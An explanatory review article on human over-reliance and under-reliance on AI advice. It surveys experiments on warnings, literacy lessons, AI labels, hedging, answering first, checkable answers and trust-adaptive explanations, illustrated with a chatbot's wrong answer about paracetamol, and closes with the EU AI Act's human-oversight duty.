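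On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice than people who didn't. When estimating the number of beans in the jars, people who saw the reminder moved less towards the advice but were no better at choosing when to follow it. The reminder may have worked by prompting people to check the advice, because they could check a logical argument against the question but couldn't verify a bean count from a photograph.

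This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each person answered only two logic questions and the reminder didn't significantly raise the share of final answers that were correct. Bo and colleagues also point out that people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time, so a reminder under every reply may stop working after a few weeks.

Urging people to be distrustful has worked less well. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. Even so, calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

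For health questions, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard one-line disclaimer with a series of cards about the risks of language models. Among the 500 participants, those who saw the cards trusted language models 0.45 standard deviations less for health information, and cards written specifically about health lowered trust further. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

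People who knew more about AI were more confident in deciding when to rely on it if they had seen the cards, while people with a low need for cognition were less confident. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone followed an answer, and people who are confident in these decisions can still get them wrong.

Ana and Ben would see the same warning. If it prompts them to read the packet, it could help Ana without harming Ben. If it only makes them uneasy about chatbots, Ben may put up with a headache he could have treated.

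### Lessons about AI

A short lesson about AI can make students reject more of its advice without making them better at spotting which advice is wrong. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested high school seniors, some of whom first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. According to a University of Warwick summary of the trial, the text did not significantly reduce over-reliance, but it led students to ignore more of the right recommendations.

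A two-hour workshop did better in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a trial with 116 pupils. Pupils who took it gave better answers in a science task and judged more accurately whether the AI was right. Pupils' self-reports didn't predict their performance, which is another reason to test such lessons on behaviour. The workshop's length may explain its success, but the two trials also used different tasks and pupils.

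Lessons can also affect which questions people take to a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Both lowered people's intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems, but not about lower-risk ones.

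That result is more selective than a general fall in trust, but it is based on what people said they would do, and it is about consulting a chatbot rather than adopting its answers. If Ana asks a pharmacist instead, she never sees the chatbot's wrong answer. Ben gives up a right answer by doing the same, but he loses little if the pharmacist is nearby.

### Labels

The European Union has required labels on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. In *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) explains that labels and watermarks are supposed to increase trust in digital media by showing which texts and images people did not make.

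Many readers don't notice a label saying that AI wrote a text. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 adults in Germany a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Afterwards, only 159 of the 383 (41.5%) reported that the text had mentioned a source, and only 135 (35%) correctly named AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to get this right.

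The label made little difference to what people thought of the text. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, and their intention to act on the text at 4.38 and 4.47. Chance could explain both differences. People who noticed the label didn't clearly trust the text less than people who missed it, though they were somewhat less willing to share it.

The label also disappeared when people passed the information on. The researchers asked everyone to write a message to a friend about the text, and only 17 of the 569 people who did so mentioned AI. (Around half of them had seen no label.)

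A nutritional scientist had checked that all the texts were correct, so a label that lowered trust in them would have done harm. The experiment can't show whether a label would protect people from a wrong text. But a label that appears on all of a chatbot's answers can't help people tell the right ones from the wrong ones. It would also tell Ana and Ben nothing new, since they opened the chatbot themselves and already know its answers come from AI.

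### Changing the answer

Changing an AI's answers so that right and wrong ones look different can help people judge which to rely on. Each of the main ways to do this has a drawback.

Wording that matches an answer's likely accuracy can help people judge whether to rely on it, but only as far as the system estimates its own accuracy well. Misplaced hedges can put people off correct answers. Highlighting the words where a model's uncertainty is high has had mixed effects. It increased agreement with the AI in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, while on the logic questions used by Bo and colleagues, it made people less likely to follow wrong advice and seemed to make them less likely to follow correct advice too.

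In the cold medicine example, "I'm not sure, but you can probably take both" would make Ana and Ben equally hesitant. "You can take both, unless your cold medicine already contains paracetamol" would be much more useful, because it names the fact that decides whether the answer is right, and they can both look that fact up.

Shorter explanations may be less persuasive, but they can also leave out details that would expose an error. If the chatbot had replied only "Yes, you can take both", Ana wouldn't have read its claim that cold medicines treat congestion, and so couldn't have noticed that hers is also meant to relieve pain.

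Developers could also warn users about possible errors by asking the model the same question several times and showing where its answers differ. This works only for errors that the model makes inconsistently. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* describes earlier research in which people were largely sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, but less so to whether they were correct. So if a chatbot gave Ana the same wrong answer ten times, it would probably look reliable to her, much as agreement between the AI's two assessments reassured people in the used-car experiment.

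Checkable sources have the best record of these options, since links made people more selective in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But opening the links takes time, and the linked page has to answer the reader's question. A link to the list of ingredients in her own cold medicine would help Ana more than a link to a general page on paracetamol.

### Making people think first

Developers can also change how people reach a decision without changing the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, such as making people wait for the AI's suggestion, ask to see it or give their own answer first. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that research, answering first reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did, but also lowered people's reported trust.

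Spillner and colleagues later found the opposite. They asked about 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and predict which students would drop out. An AI system gave a prediction for each of 15 students and was wrong about four. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, while the others made their own first.

People who chose first had about 1.6 times the odds of following a wrong prediction. If people would otherwise follow half of the wrong predictions, they would follow about 61% when they chose first. Explanations had no clear effect on over-reliance with either procedure.

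Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Another possible reason is that someone who first makes the same mistake as the AI, then sees the AI give the same answer, has little reason to check again. The measure of over-reliance includes these cases because it counts every wrong prediction that a person accepted.

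The result is based on only four wrong predictions, and participants had nothing at stake and got no feedback until the end. It also conflicts with a study, described by Spillner and colleagues, in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they gave their own judgement first. Bo and colleagues asked for a first answer partly because they expected people to over-rely more without one. If answering first can raise over-reliance, experiments that require it may exaggerate the problem for some tasks.

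Spillner and colleagues also found that people's reported trust in the system had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often they agreed with it. Explanations raised reported trust among people who chose first and lowered it slightly among those who didn't, but didn't clearly affect how often either group followed the AI.

Answering first probably wouldn't protect Ana. She doesn't know what is in her cold medicine, so she might guess that two extra tablets are fine and then get the same answer from the chatbot. Thinking harder does much less for someone who is missing a fact than for someone who already has the knowledge they need, such as the rules of arithmetic for the pen puzzle.

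Another way to make people think is to give them the reasoning without the conclusion. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one group read an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, or a calculation without its last step. These people were better at keeping their own answers when the advice was wrong, on both the logic questions and the jars. But they took considerably longer, and with the jars they also made less use of good advice by one of the paper's measures. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

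### Making answers easier to check

People may accept wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it seems worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), where people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route much easier to check. Explanations often fail to do this elsewhere, perhaps because a fluent argument can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

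General trust affects whether people check an answer because it affects how many errors they expect. Suppose Ben thinks that one chatbot answer in 20 is wrong. If a proper check takes ten minutes, he can expect to spend 200 minutes for each error he finds, but if it takes ten seconds, he can expect to spend just over three. Ana trusts chatbots more and expects only one error in 100, so finding each error would take her about 1,000 minutes with the slow check and 17 with the quick one. She has less reason than Ben to make either check, but she might still make the quick one for a question about medicine.

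The chatbot could therefore add a line such as "Look for paracetamol in the list of active ingredients on the packet." Ana would find it and not take the tablets, while Ben would find nothing and take them. Both would see the same line, and neither would have to change their opinion of chatbots. Unlike a hedge, the line doesn't require the system to detect which of its answers are wrong.

A quick check like this isn't always available. If a chatbot wrongly tells Ana that a mole is harmless, she has no packet to read, and a link to photographs of other moles might falsely reassure her. For questions like that, the best advice may be to see a doctor.

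### Adapting to the user's trust

A warning that helps someone who trusts AI too much may be wrong for someone who trusts it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested assistants that change their behaviour as the user's trust changes, in *Adjust for Trust*. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings measure learned trust in one system, not general trust in AI.

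Doctors' trust was related to both accepting the AI's wrong diagnoses and rejecting its right ones. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In one experiment, the AI added a three- or four-sentence argument for its answer whenever the user's trust was below 5. At these moments, the argument made users 13% to 31% less likely to reject right answers, depending on the task and the AI's confidence scores, and made their final decisions 10% to 19% more accurate. In another experiment, the AI gave reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. This made users 10% to 23% less likely to follow wrong answers and made their decisions 8% to 20% more accurate.

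Doctors who always saw supporting arguments made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw them. Making users with high trust wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance, but showing users with low trust a message that the AI was thinking did not reduce how often they rejected correct answers.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested both kinds of explanation with a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows the results for science questions when trust was low or high and the model disagreed with the user's first answer.

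| | No adaptation | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers followed, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Across all these moments, the share of right answers people rejected and the share of wrong answers they followed added up to 83.5% without adaptation and 68.2% with it. The share of right answers they followed was therefore 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of wrong answers they followed without adaptation, and 31.8 points higher with it.

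Better discrimination could explain the wider gap, but so could a shift away from accepting almost everything or almost nothing, which would still be a benefit. People at either extreme treat right and wrong answers nearly alike, so moving them towards the middle widens the gap even if their d-prime stays the same.

The presence of a counter-explanation from Llama may also have been a valid cue to the model's uncertainty. The researchers had the model attempt each question ten times and took its most common answer. A counter-explanation could appear only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer, so users saw one only when the model had been inconsistent. Some of the improvement could therefore come from showing users the model's uncertainty, regardless of how much they trusted the model.

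The experiments were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each group. The main comparisons also cover only moments of low or high trust. Because an explanation can change how often a person has such moments later, the groups may have come to differ in more than the explanations they saw.

The biggest practical obstacle is finding out how much a user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right and how confident it had been. In new sessions, the correlation between these estimates and users' reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods scored above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting moments of low or high trust, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. A developer would have to ask users directly, and few people would want to rate a chatbot after every answer.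 Ordinary users also rarely learn immediately whether an answer was right.

Adapting to trust can also backfire. If Ana trusted the chatbot highly, it might add the warning she needs, that her cold medicine could already contain paracetamol. If she distrusted it, it would instead give her an extra argument for the wrong answer, even though her distrust was protecting her. The same kind of argument would help Ben if he were doubtful. The design helps on average only if users with low trust reject more good advice than bad, which depends on how accurate the system is.

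A company could also keep the arguments that persuade doubtful users and drop the reasons for doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such designs to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This requirement addresses a person's general readiness to follow AI, so it resembles a warning more than a change to individual answers.

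Other parts of Article 14 come closer to helping overseers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. To interpret an output correctly, a doctor needs valid cues and some way to check them, and awareness of automation bias provides neither.

The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, Article 14 would generally not cover an everyday chatbot like the one Ana and Ben consulted, though it could cover software that helps doctors diagnose patients.

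A notice about automation bias could lead a hospital's doctors to reject more of the system's correct diagnoses without catching more of its wrong ones, much as happened with the high school students and their puzzles. The hospital could test this by giving doctors past cases with known diagnoses, including some that the system got wrong, and counting how many correct and wrong outputs they accept with and without the notice.
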